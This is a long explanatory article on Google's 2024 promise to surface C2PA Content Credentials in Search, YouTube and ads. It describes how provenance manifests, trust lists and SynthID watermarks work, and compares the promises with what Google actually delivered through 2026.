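# Google's September 2024 Plan to Show C2PA Content Credentials Across Its Products

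## What Google promised in September 2024 and how Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it changed. They are usually stored inside the image, video or audio file itself. An industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the technical standard for these records, and the standard is also called C2PA. On 17 September 2024, Google announced that it would begin reading Content Credentials in some of its products. *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, by Google's vice president for trust and safety, Laurie Richardson (2024), explains what this would mean for Search, advertising and YouTube.

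Google had joined the coalition seven months earlier. C2PA (2024) announced on 8 February that the company would have a seat on the steering committee with Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic, and that its membership included YouTube. At that point Google was only "actively exploring" a use for Content Credentials in its products. During the first half of 2024 it worked with the other members on version 2.1 of the standard, the version that Richardson said Google would bring to its products.

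### The wording for each product

Richardson's statements differ a good deal in strength, which matters for judging later what Google delivered.

Google's firmest promise was for Search. It said people "will be able to" use "About this image", a panel with background on a picture, to see whether AI tools created or edited an image that contains C2PA metadata. The panel was available in Google Images, Lens (search by picture) and Circle to Search (search by circling something on a phone screen). Google planned to add this information "over the coming months". Richardson promised only to show whether AI tools were used, not the camera model, the list of edits or the name of the signer.

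She said Google's ad systems "are starting to integrate" the metadata, and that the goal was to expand this over time and use the signals "to inform how we enforce key policies". She named no policy, gave no date and mentioned no notice that a viewer of an ad would see, so an outsider would have had trouble telling whether Google had done it.

Google said it was "exploring" ways to show YouTube viewers C2PA information when a camera had captured the content, so the idea concerned real footage, not AI video. For YouTube, it promised only "more updates" by the end of 2024.

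For all of these, Google promised that it "will ensure" its products check files against the "forthcoming" C2PA Trust List, which names the certificate authorities whose certificates identify a trusted signer. This was a firm commitment, but it depended on a list that other people still had to finish.

*Google is Adding C2PA Image Content Credentials to Search and Ads*, a report by the photography site PetaPixel, noted that the plan works only for files that carry the metadata. Files without it vastly outnumbered those with it, and very few cameras wrote it (PetaPixel's example of one that did was the Leica M11-P). Richardson acknowledged that there was "no silver bullet" and encouraged other services and hardware makers to adopt the standard.

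### What a manifest contains

The basic unit of Content Credentials is the manifest, a signed bundle of statements about a file. The camera or program that produces the file also produces the manifest.

A Content Credential starts with statements, which C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, calls assertions. They can cover the capture device, the edits, a thumbnail and much else. According to a technical working group paper from C2PA (2025), there are 20 standard types, companies can define their own, and two types are compulsory. One of the compulsory assertions lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". An action can include a digital source type, a standard value for whether the material came from a camera, an AI model or a mixture. This is the natural field to check to find out whether AI made a picture.

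The other compulsory statement ties the manifest to the file by means of a hash. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and changing even one bit of the data gives a different string. The device hashes the file, leaving out at least the space where the manifest itself will sit. It then hashes each statement, lists those hashes in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. In symbols, with $F$ for the file's bytes, $E$ for the bytes left out, $A_i$ for the statements and $H$ for the hash function:

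$$h = H(F \setminus E), \qquad C = \big(H(A_1), \dots, H(A_n)\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}(C)$$

The value $h$ is stored in one of the statements. If somebody alters the picture, $h$ no longer matches it. If they also change $h$, the hash of that statement no longer matches the claim. If they then change the claim, the signature $s$ fails. To avoid detection, a forger needs a signing key or has to find bytes that the hash doesn't cover.

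An X.509 certificate, the kind websites use to identify themselves to browsers, links the key to a signer. Since version 2.0, from January 2024, the core standard has treated the signer as hardware or software, never as a person. In *Content Credentials & the C2PA*, slides for a web standards group, Parsons and Rosenthol (2024) summed this up as recording how content was made rather than who made it. A credential may therefore identify the camera model but not the photographer.

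### One photograph, three programs

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes its statements, hashes the picture, signs the claim and embeds the manifest in the JPEG. A checker then recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it. If all three checks succeed, it can report that nobody has changed the protected part of the file since this camera signed it. The open-source checking library documented on docs.rs grades the result as "invalid", "valid" (the structure and the cryptography hold) or "trusted" (the certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list), so a file signed with a self-made certificate can be graded "valid" at most.

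C2PA's specification describes such a manifest as valid indefinitely, which is an overstatement because certificates expire. A trusted time stamp, in which an outside authority confirms when the signature existed, avoids this problem, but a camera in the field is often offline and cannot get one. C2PA's working group acknowledged in a 2025 paper that the manifest then becomes invalid when the certificate expires, unless somebody adds a time stamp before that. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis by university, private and US National Security Agency researchers, reports that an image from a pilot programme of Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

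Next the photographer opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program first validates the camera's manifest and records the result. The photographer then brightens the picture and removes a lamppost with a generative AI tool. On export, the program adds a second manifest with its own list of actions, a hash of the edited pixels and its own signature. It keeps the camera's manifest in the file as the record of an "ingredient".

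A checker can now confirm that the exported picture has not changed since the editing program signed it, and that the camera's manifest is the same one the program took in. It can also report the AI edit if the program recorded it. It cannot repeat the hash check on the camera's original, because those pixels are gone. C2PA says in its plain-language explainer that this is why the editing program has to store the result of its own check. A viewer who is told which camera took an edited picture is therefore relying on the editing program as well as the camera.

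Then somebody opens the edited picture in an older program and saves a copy. The program writes out the pixels and drops the metadata, including both manifests. A checker finds no manifests in the copy and cannot tell that there ever were any. C2PA acknowledges in its security considerations that the standard makes tampering detectable but does not protect against complete removal. If the program had kept the manifests and recompressed the pixels, the hash would not have matched and the checker would have reported a mismatch.

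If the photographer reopens the stripped copy in the supporting program, the program starts a new history, and a checker can flag that the starting file's provenance was unknown. C2PA also has an optional recovery method, in which a checker can use an invisible watermark in the picture, or a fingerprint computed from it, to find a copy of the manifest in an online store. This works only if someone put the copy there beforehand. Because fingerprints match only approximately, C2PA recommends that a person review the search results. Social media platforms routinely lose the data when they resize or recompress uploads, and outside testers have since measured how often this happens.

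### What version 2.1 changed

Richardson said version 2.1 protected against "a wider range of tampering attacks" because it had stricter requirements for validating a file's history. An earlier complaint by the forensic researcher Neal Krawetz supported the case for stricter validation. In slides from May 2024, he objected that anyone relying on the system had to trust that new signers hadn't altered earlier claims and that the checking tools worked properly.

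The version history in the specification dates 2.1 to September 2024. C2PA states there that the version addresses all publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities, but it does not list them, so a reader has to infer the attacks from the repairs. The change closest to Krawetz's complaint is that validation of ingredients became compulsory. An editing program may no longer take in a file with a broken or forged history and simply put its own good signature on top. Other changes in validation:

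- Checkers now verify the hashes of extra data containers inside a manifest, which makes it harder to swap their contents unnoticed.
- There is a set procedure for two manifests that have the same identifier, the situation that arises when somebody tries to pass off one manifest as another.
- Checkers have to deal with "orphaned" manifests, which sit in the file without belonging to its recorded history.
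- Time stamps got detailed validation rules and a separate trust list for the authorities that issue them.

Every standard manifest must also contain a "created" or "opened" action, so that each history has a stated beginning. Parsons and Rosenthol connected this requirement with a closer link between actions and digital source types, which they expected to make AI use easier to identify. This was probably the most useful change for Google's Search promise.

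C2PA's statement about known vulnerabilities may well have been accurate in September 2024, but researchers soon reported more. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and found that attackers could still replace a time stamp undetected, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Checkers could conform to the standard without looking up whether a certificate had been revoked, and conforming checkers sometimes gave opposite results for the same file.

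Excluding data from the hash also caused a problem. Version 2.2 let signers exclude ordinary metadata from one of the standard hashes. Excluding data such as location helps privacy because people can remove it later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts GPS coordinates in the excluded part. The researchers changed the coordinates in a signed photo, and a conforming checker displayed the false location with no warning. They say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

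### The trust list

A signature by itself proves only that the holder of some key signed. The C2PA Trust List is meant to help identify the signer. It lists the authorities that may issue certificates to products that meet C2PA's requirements. If a checker finds one of these authorities at the end of the certificate chain, it can treat the signer as known.

C2PA wrote the trust list into version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024, but the public list took much longer. On 20 August 2024, four weeks before Google's announcement, Parsons and Rosenthol still had "LOTS of details to work out". Until then, and for some time after, early users relied on an Interim Trust List that determined which signers C2PA's public Verify website showed as known.

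The official list began operating in 2025 as part of C2PA's Conformance Program, which certifies products and certificate authorities. *Raising the bar for trust*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that supplies open-source tools for the standard, dates the soft launch to June 2025, while a later C2PA release dates the launch to late 2025. The list was certainly accepting authorities by September 2025, when *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025) announced that certificate company's inclusion. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Checkers may still consult it for older files but must distinguish its signers from those on the official list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, and the Verify website was still using the interim list in early 2026.

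Google therefore had no public official list to check against for at least nine months after promising to use one. Anything it showed users before mid-2025 must have relied on some other list.

To join the program, makers give C2PA evidence about their products' design and security, and the certificate records one of two security levels. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level. Golaszewski and colleagues question how much certification proves. They object that it depends largely on what makers report about themselves, and that no one examines how the product works or its source code.

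### What a valid or missing credential proves

Even a flawless signature system would show only who signed which statements. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". How much to believe the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

In 2025, a Nikon camera became the standard example of how a genuine signature can imply a false history. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera's Multiple Exposure mode, which combines pictures, accepted an unsigned image as one of them and signed the result. Adam Horshack, who demonstrated the flaw, used it to make the camera sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but months later Golaszewski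 and colleagues found that one conforming checker still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

Nikon's flaw was a fixable bug, but a camera works as designed when it signs a photo of a staged scene or of a good print of a fake. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also notes that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A valid credential that doesn't mention AI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

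A missing credential is even weaker evidence. The file could be an AI fake whose maker removed the record, but it could just as easily be an honest photo that came from an older camera or passed through a messaging app. On whether to distrust files without credentials, C2PA says "Maybe" and adds that people should assume nothing from the presence or absence of credentials alone. PetaPixel, however, had described the eventual hope as users trusting only images that carry the data. Because so few images carry it, trusting only those would mean rejecting most real photographs.

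SynthID, the other technology in Richardson's post, has nearly the opposite strengths. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes it as a watermarking tool specifically for AI-generated content. The watermark is part of the pixels or the sound, so it can survive the loss of metadata. In a 2026 case reported in The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark in a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell was still readable after people had taken screenshots and shared them across several platforms. But SynthID carries no edit history, cannot authenticate a camera photo, and works only if the maker of the AI tool takes part. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata. Young and colleagues favour linking the two methods, so that a checker can use the watermark to find the signed manifest after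 the file has lost its own copy.

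## Images in Search, and the checks Google added later

On 13 November 2024, eight weeks after Richardson's post, Google told website owners that Search "now supports" C2PA metadata in "About this image". The trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reported the change that day in *New: Google Search Supports C2PA Metadata For About This Image Feature*. Google also added a passage to its guide for site owners, *Image metadata in Google Images*. Going by these statements, Google kept its most definite promise on time.

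Richardson had used "will be able to" in the promise, but Google wrote more cautiously in the guide that it "can" extract details from the metadata and "may" show them.

### Which signatures count

Google requires the signing device, program or service to have adopted version 2.1 or later of the standard and to have a certificate from an authority on the C2PA Trust List.

The version rule excludes pictures from any camera or program that still uses an older version. Version 2.1 was about two months old in November 2024, so most signed pictures already on the web probably did not meet the rule. Updating a camera would help only with pictures it took afterwards.

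The certificate rule excludes anyone who signs with a self-made certificate and any maker whose certificate was only on the interim list. The official list was not yet open when Google announced support, so if the rule is taken literally, no image could qualify that day. Google mentions no substitute list in the guide.

Search Engine Roundtable's reporter wondered how the feature would handle an image he had generated with Midjourney, an AI image tool, and then edited in Photoshop. If the Midjourney file had no manifest, Photoshop could record only the opening of a file of unknown origin and the edits that followed. The panel could then show a valid history for the image that doesn't mention Midjourney.

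Google also reads an older, unsigned kind of label. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry body, defines a metadata field for the digital source type. Google supports four of its values, all for pictures made wholly or partly by AI or another algorithm. Anyone can change this field with ordinary editing software, and Google warns in its help page for searchers, *Learn more about an image*, that it may be inaccurate.

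This makes the feature hard to test from outside Google. A note in the panel that AI made a picture doesn't prove that Google read a C2PA manifest, because the note could come from the unsigned IPTC field. A note that a camera took the picture is better evidence, since none of the four supported IPTC values covers camera photos. The panel also has an "Info from" line showing who confirmed the details.

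### From a web page to the panel

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a phone that signs its photos, and a newspaper puts it on its website. The record can get lost at any of these stages:

1. The newspaper's publishing system takes in the file and may strip the metadata. Google acknowledges in its guide that this makes files smaller and pages faster. It asks sites to keep the creator, credit and copyright fields where possible, but doesn't include C2PA manifests among its examples.
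2. The system makes smaller copies for different screens. Google's own sample code offers one picture at widths of 320, 480 and 800 pixels. The history survives this step only if the resizing program supports the standard and signs each copy.
3. Google's crawler looks for the picture. It has to reach both the page and the image file without a login, and the site must not have blocked it.
4. Google applies its two conditions and decides whether to show anything. It does not explain in the guide when it would leave out details that qualify.
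5. The reader has to go looking. In Google Images this means opening the picture, opening a menu and choosing "About this image". In Lens and Circle to Search it means swiping up through the results and selecting a tab.

Google had extended the panel to Lens and Circle to Search only in July 2024, as Hebbar (2024) announced in *New ways to access About this image*. In March 2026 the panel was still unavailable in some regions, and users could open it through Lens only in Google's phone app.

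Google says the details it shows about a picture may be specific to the site where the searcher found it. If another site copies a newspaper's photo and drops the metadata, a reader who finds it there may see no history, even though the pictures look identical.

The first two stages probably account for the most missing credentials, and both take place on other companies' servers. Even if Google displayed every credential that reached it, most pictures in Search would still appear without one.

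### Pixel photos and Gemini images

Google could reduce the shortage of signed pictures by signing its own. In September 2025, its security blog described how the new Pixel 10 phones support Content Credentials in Pixel Camera and Google Photos (Google, 2025). The certificates are set up so that nobody can use them to link one photo to another or to the photographer. The phone also produces its own trusted time stamps, even offline, so that a photo's credentials can still be verified after the certificate expires.

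If a photo already has valid credentials, the Google Photos phone app records and signs every further edit, including a simple crop. If it has none, Google's help pages say the app adds them only when the user saves an AI edit. Cropping an old photo without credentials therefore leaves it unsigned, but removing a stranger from it with Magic Eraser, Google's generative retouching tool, adds a signed record. As a result, older pictures that have credentials after passing through Google Photos will tend to be ones altered with AI.

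Google's AI images followed in November. In *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced that images from Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, would carry C2PA metadata if made in the Gemini app, Vertex AI (Google's cloud service for developers) or Google Ads. The rollout began that week. These files suited Google's promise for Search well because their manifests could show whether AI had made the image.

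Still, Google's SynthID watermark was already in wide use. Kohli and Richardson reported that over 20 billion items carried it, and by May 2026 Google counted over 100 billion images and videos. Google gave no comparable number for signed files in either announcement.

According to Southern (2026), in *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*, Gemini users have been able since August 2026 to turn off the visible mark on the images, videos and music they generate, but SynthID and the C2PA data stay in the file. Viewers need a checking tool to find SynthID or the C2PA data in such a picture.

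### The second announcement for Search

The November 2025 post also introduced a check in the Gemini app. A user could upload an image and ask whether AI had made it, and Gemini would look for SynthID and combine the result with "its own reasoning". Kohli and Richardson said that Google would add C2PA checks "over time".

On 19 May 2026 the same two executives set out Google's next steps in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Google added SynthID checks to Search that day and planned to add them to Chrome "over the coming weeks". It also started C2PA checks in the Gemini app and planned to bring them to Search and Chrome "in the coming months". In Search, people would ask something like "Is this made with AI?" through Lens, Circle to Search or AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Search.

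Google had already announced C2PA support in Search eighteen months earlier, but the two announcements probably describe different features. "About this image" shows background on a picture that Google has found on the web. The newer check answers a direct question, and Google intends it to go further by reporting whether a file is an unaltered camera original and, if not, which tools changed it. Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search feature can tell you if an image was AI-generated* describes an example from Google in which the answer identifies a photo as taken on a Pixel and later edited with AI in Google Photos.

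A less flattering explanation is that the 2024 feature had produced so little that Google was effectively starting again. Richardson and Kohli listed YouTube's AI labels and Backstory, a Google DeepMind research tool, among the things the C2PA check built on, but not "About this image". Both explanations could be true, but outsiders can't judge the second without figures on how often the panel displays C2PA data.

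Google was also unclear about the dates in *5 Takeaways from Google I/O 2026*, a summary of its annual developer conference. Google (2026) wrote that it was expanding both kinds of check to Search and Chrome but gave no timing for either, so someone who read only the summary could easily have concluded that the two were arriving together.

The SynthID and C2PA checks did not arrive together. By October 2026, Google DeepMind was telling people on its SynthID page that Gemini, Search and Chrome would all look for a SynthID watermark. It didn't mention C2PA there, though a page about SynthID might well leave it out. Google does not appear to have announced the launch of the C2PA check in Search or Chrome by early December, more than six months after the May post. A quiet or partial launch is possible, but the check had probably not launched yet.

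### Which tool reads what

By then Google had several checking tools, and they do not look for the same thing.

| Tool | What it reads | When Google introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| "About this image" in Search | C2PA data and unsigned IPTC labels | C2PA support announced in November 2024 |
| Google Photos on phones | C2PA data | Announced with the Pixel 10 in 2025 |
| Gemini app | SynthID and C2PA data | SynthID in November 2025, C2PA in May 2026 |
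| Questions in Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search | SynthID; C2PA promised | May 2026 |
| Gemini in Chrome | SynthID; C2PA promised | Between May and October 2026 |
| Google Messages on Android | C2PA data | September 2026 |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID only | Open to everyone since October 2026 |

Gemini is the only one Google has clearly described as reading both. In August 2026 its C2PA check worked on the web and on Android, with iPhones to follow "soon", according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. A successful check summarizes the file's origin, edit history and any use of AI, and names the company that signed the information.

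Gemini's requirements are stricter than those for "About this image". It supports credentials that use C2PA version 2.2 or later and come from products on C2PA's Conforming Products List, which names individual products rather than certificate authorities. A picture signed under version 2.1 could therefore qualify for the Search panel but fail in Gemini. Google Photos supports only versions 2.1 and 2.2. The same file may get different results across Google products even if nothing is wrong with it.

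Neither Gemini nor Photos supports metadata stored separately from the file. This appears to rule out C2PA's optional recovery method, so these tools can't recover a manifest once a website has stripped it. Gemini can still check for a SynthID watermark, and Google advises people who upload a screenshot to crop it closely around the image. Cropping may help with the watermark, but it can't restore a manifest.

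Users also have to sign in and submit one file at a time, no larger than 100 megabytes, and they get about ten image checks a day. That is enough for someone with a suspicious picture, but a newsroom couldn't sort through hundreds of images this way.

Google added C2PA data to Google Messages, where people often receive pictures with no web page around them. According to Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, users can see it by holding down on a photo, video or audio clip, tapping "Info" and scrolling to "How this was made". The web version of Messages doesn't have the feature. If the file has no compatible credentials, the section doesn't appear.

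Messages and Photos sometimes display "may have been edited by AI tools". This happens when another company's program has recorded an edit but not whether AI performed it. The signature can be valid and the viewer still won't learn whether AI made the edit, which Google promised to show.

Google began testing the SynthID Detector website with journalists and researchers in 2025. In May 2026, Kohli told The Verge (2026) that the company had scrapped plans for a dedicated SynthID portal, a decision that would have left people dependent on Google's Gemini-powered products. Google reversed that decision five months later. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented the Detector as a standalone service for the public, and Southern (2026), in *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*, reported that it was available worldwide in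 English.

The Detector finds watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind expects Apple to follow. As of August, Gemini recognised only Google's own SynthID marks, even though other companies had begun using the technology, so the Detector would be the better choice for checking a screenshot of an OpenAI image.

Its results are easy to misread, though. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, quotes Google's warning on the site, "This is not a general AI detector". A "Watermark not detected" result can mean that a camera took the picture, that another company's AI made it, or that heavy editing destroyed the watermark. Google also acknowledges that the detector very rarely reports a watermark in files that never had one.

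The watermark is hard to remove by accident. Rijo cites an October 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers tested SynthID-O, a version for outside companies. Under the worst alterations they tried, it detected 99.72% of marked images with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while the next best method detected 83.37%. Those figures apply to SynthID-O, not the public website, and measure only how well the system finds marks that are there. The Detector should return "not detected" for an untouched Pixel 10 photo. To learn that a camera took the photo, the user has to give the original file to a tool that reads C2PA data.

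## Labels on YouTube and in Google's ads

Google announced a working C2PA feature for YouTube before it announced one for Search or ads, although Richardson had said the company was only exploring the YouTube idea. Tubefilter's *YouTube shares the deets about where its videos come from* (2024) reported on 16 October, a month after her post, that YouTube had a notice reading "Captured with a camera".

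### "Captured with a camera"

The notice appears in the expanded description below a video, in a section headed "How this content was made". It means that a camera or other recording device captured the video and that nobody has edited its sound or picture since.

According to YouTube's help pages, to get the notice, creators must film with a camera, program or app that supports version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard and upload the video without editing its sound or visuals. YouTube adds the notice when it detects the right metadata in the file.

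The first video with the notice came from Truepic, a company that makes tools for authenticating media. Truepic's Jeff McGregor filmed it at the San Diego Zoo's elephant enclosure, the setting of the first YouTube video. Sherif Hanna, Google's product lead for C2PA, wrote on Threads that people had been working towards this day for many years. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* called the notice an important step, but conceded that one could see it as just a section of text in the description of select videos.

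Few videos qualify, partly because few cameras can sign video. Tubefilter noted at the launch that the major camera makers were still adding support. Sony's PXW-Z300 camcorder, released in the summer of 2025, was billed as the world's first authenticity-ready camera for video, according to RedShark News. If that was right, creators had to rely on apps and other software for most of the notice's first year.

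Sony then extended video signing to some of its other cameras through firmware updates. Digital Camera World's *Social feeds are being flooded by AI fakes* reported that some popular models would not get it until after November 2025, and one not until 2026. By spring 2026 Sony listed nine supported models, but users needed a licence and the service was still in beta. It covered only MP4 files up to a certain data rate and excluded 8K, slow-motion and fast-motion footage.

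The ban on edits probably excludes even more videos. Most people who publish on YouTube cut their footage, add music or titles, or correct the colour. Editing programs that support C2PA can record such changes, but YouTube doesn't use that record for its notice. A broadcaster's news report assembled from signed clips doesn't qualify, even if every cut is recorded.

YouTube is less clear about how it treats small edits. It first says that the video must have no edits to sound or visuals, but then advises creators to avoid "significant alterations" to them. A creator who only wants to trim two seconds from the start can't tell whether the notice will still appear.

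A video can also lose the notice without being edited. For example, saving a file to a phone photo album that doesn't support version 2.1 may break the chain of provenance, according to YouTube. YouTube therefore tells viewers that a missing notice doesn't mean anyone altered the video.

YouTube also admits that a fake video can carry valid credentials if someone films it on a screen, just as a signed photo of a printed fake can. Somebody could generate a video, play it on a good monitor, film the monitor with a signing camera and upload the recording unedited. YouTube calls this "air-gapping" and says such footage isn't eligible for the notice, but it leaves detection to the camera makers and warns that their methods may vary in quality for now. Depth verification can help distinguish a real scene from a flat screen, but Sony's service did not support it on the PXW-Z300.

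### Credentials that report AI use

By March 2026 YouTube was also using Content Credentials to label AI-generated videos, a use Richardson had not mentioned in 2024. If a file has valid credentials under version 2.1 or later, and they indicate that AI made the entire video, YouTube tells viewers in the description and sometimes on the video player.

A notice based on Content Credentials often has an "Info from" line below it that names the signer, as in "About this image". This helps viewers judge the claim, because a statement signed by the company whose AI tool made the video is better evidence than an uploader's word.

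The rule covers only videos made entirely by AI. If a creator generates a clip with an AI tool that signs its output and uploads the file unchanged, YouTube can read the credentials and add the notice. If she cuts the clip into a film she shot herself, the rule no longer applies, even if her editing program recorded everything correctly. If she exports the clip from a program that drops metadata, YouTube receives no credentials. The rule therefore works best on people who upload a generator's file unchanged, and most of them are probably not trying to hide anything.

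### The changes of May 2026

YouTube began requiring creators to declare realistic AI content in 2024. In May 2026 it made the labels easier to see and began adding them to undeclared videos that its systems flagged. According to heise online's *YouTube*, the AI notice had previously appeared in the expanded description.

According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, realistic-looking videos that AI generated or meaningfully altered now carry a label directly below the player, or on top of the picture in Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. The label stays in the expanded description for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos. YouTube did not announce a new position for the "Captured with a camera" label, so viewers still have to open the description to see it.

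YouTube also began adding labels automatically when a creator doesn't say whether she used AI and its systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use". She can usually remove the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use in YouTube Studio, the site's tool for creators, but she can't remove one based on C2PA data showing that the video is fully AI-generated.

YouTube now has several reasons for telling viewers how a video was made, and only two involve C2PA. YouTube's October 2026 help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, adds labels applied after manual review to the list of those that creators cannot change.

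| Ground for the notice | What viewers see | Can the creator remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA data from a camera, with no edits | "Captured with a camera" | Not stated |
| C2PA data saying AI made the whole video | AI label | No |
| Creator used YouTube's own AI tools, such as Veo or Dream Screen | AI label | No |
| Creator declared AI use | AI label | Not stated |
| YouTube's systems detected AI | AI label | In most cases |
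| YouTube added the label after manual review | AI label | No |

It is reasonable to treat C2PA data as firmer than automatic detection, since a detector only makes an estimate. But an uploader can avoid the permanent label by stripping the credentials first, which weakens the rule considerably. YouTube's detector may still flag the video, but the uploader can then answer "No". The rule then depends on the threat of punishment. YouTube says it may manually label or remove the videos of creators who consistently fail to disclose AI use, or remove those creators from the programme through which they earn money.

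YouTube is also less precise on its October help page than it was in May. It now says that it may add an AI label to "content that contains C2PA metadata", and that creators can't change the label on such content. YouTube almost certainly still means files whose metadata marks them as fully AI-generated, because the literal wording would also cover untouched camera recordings, which would contradict its own camera notice.

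C2PA data doesn't determine where YouTube puts the label. The prominent position depends on whether the video looks real. The digital source type can show that AI made a video, but not whether it looks real, so YouTube has to judge that in some other way.

YouTube still relies on creators to disclose most of the content it wants labelled. They have to declare AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. They don't have to declare beauty filters, AI-written scripts or a clone of their own voice. They now also have to declare AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video, and Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, reported in October that labels for it had reached both YouTube Music and the main app. YouTube says a label alone doesn't affect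 how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

### C2PA data in ad enforcement

Google does not appear to have published any account of using C2PA data to enforce its ad policies, the goal Richardson had set. There is no public example of an ad Google blocked because of C2PA data, and no figure for how many ads it checks using that data.

Google's yearly ad safety reports would be an obvious place for such an account. *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report* (Rodriguez, 2025) credits more than 50 improvements to Google's language models, which helped the company spot signs of fraud, such as illegitimate payment information, when someone opened an account. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads, and removed more than 602 million for the violations most closely associated with scams. It credits Google's Gemini models and does not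 mention C2PA. According to the advertising trade site PPC Land, those models analyse signals including account age, patterns of behaviour and campaign structure.

Google also reports on its ads business under the European Union's code on disinformation, which asks companies to describe how they find ads that break their rules. Its September 2025 report mentioned C2PA, but as an organisation Google belonged to and a standard it was helping to develop. In the March 2026 report, Google (2026) wrote that automated systems, human reviewers or both check all new and edited ads. It had copied this answer from the previous report because there was "no new information to share". If C2PA data had become an important part of ad review in the meantime, this would have been a natural place to say so.

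Google could still be using the data. Under the EU code, companies should not reveal details that would help people evade their checks. C2PA could be one minor signal among many that Google uses, which would be consistent with Richardson's wording.

C2PA data would do little against the worst advertisers, because a scammer careful enough to fake a celebrity endorsement can also delete the metadata from the file. Google describes a campaign in late 2023 and 2024 in which scammers used the likenesses of public figures, often in deepfakes. It responded with a dedicated team, automated models trained to find similar ads, and a policy change that let it suspend accounts faster.

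C2PA data might be more useful for checking ordinary advertisers' disclosures. Google requires election advertisers to tick a box if an ad contains synthetic or altered content that matters to its claims. If an advertiser left the box empty but the file's credentials recorded AI generation, Google would have a good reason to review the ad again. Google has not said publicly that it makes this comparison.

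### "How this ad was made"

On 9 July 2026, Sharma (2026), in *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, announced a "How this ad was made" section in Google's My Ad Center, the panel that opens from the three-dot menu or information icon on an ad. The section shows whether an advertiser used AI to create or edit the ad, and it covers ads on Search, YouTube and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles and videos. The rollout seems to have been gradual, since reporters at Android Authority could not find the section on their devices that month.

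If the advertiser made the ad with Google's generative AI tools, Google adds the information automatically. For other ads, the panel depends mainly on what the advertiser declares through a new setting. Google's developer documentation for Display & Video 360, its system for large ad buyers, describes an optional field that takes the value "IS_SYNTHETIC" or "NOT_SYNTHETIC". Choosing "IS_SYNTHETIC" puts a visible label on the ad in regions with AI labelling rules. Because the advertiser supplies the answer, the process can work without anyone reading the file's provenance data.

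Sharma names SynthID as a signal that Google embeds in the output of its AI tools, but does not mention C2PA. *AI Transparency in ads*, a Google help page about the same system, mentions C2PA only as metadata in the images and videos that advertisers make with Google's own tools. Google therefore discloses that it writes C2PA data into ads, but has not explained what it does with C2PA data in ads made with other tools.

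There is one possible exception. According to PPC Land, Google's documentation allows it to add a label without the advertiser's input in three cases:

- The law in a region requires Google itself to label the ad.
- The advertiser uses one of Google's fully automated tools to generate and run the ad.
- Google receives "signals from other platforms" that AI was involved.

Advertisers can't remove these labels. It's unclear from PPC Land's account whether the signals from other platforms include C2PA data from another company's AI generator or are something simpler, such as an AI label that a YouTube video already had before an advertiser reused it. Even if C2PA data triggers some labels, that would be disclosure, not the policy enforcement that Richardson described.

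### Visible labels on the ads themselves

Few people are likely to open a menu to check how an ad was made. Google puts a visible label on the ad itself only where local rules require one. In July 2026, this applied to campaigns aimed at the European Union, India or New York. Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*, a law firm's summary, notes that Google's policies follow local rules and don't require a label on every AI-made ad.

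A bakery might generate a picture of a cake with a non-Google AI tool and use it in two ad campaigns, one for Toronto and one for New York. If the bakery declares the AI use, people in both cities can find it in the panel, but only the New York campaign gets a label on the ad. If the bakery doesn't declare it, people in both cities may not learn that AI was used, unless one of Google's automatic cases applies.

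The timing also suggests that new laws, more than the 2024 plan, led Google to build the system. Google announced the panel 24 days before the EU's disclosure duty took effect on 2 August. In *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)*, it presents the new setting as a way to help advertisers comply with such rules, but warns that using it doesn't guarantee compliance. Advertisers can also design their own labels, though Google advises keeping them away from the outer 5.5 percent of the picture because its systems may crop them out.

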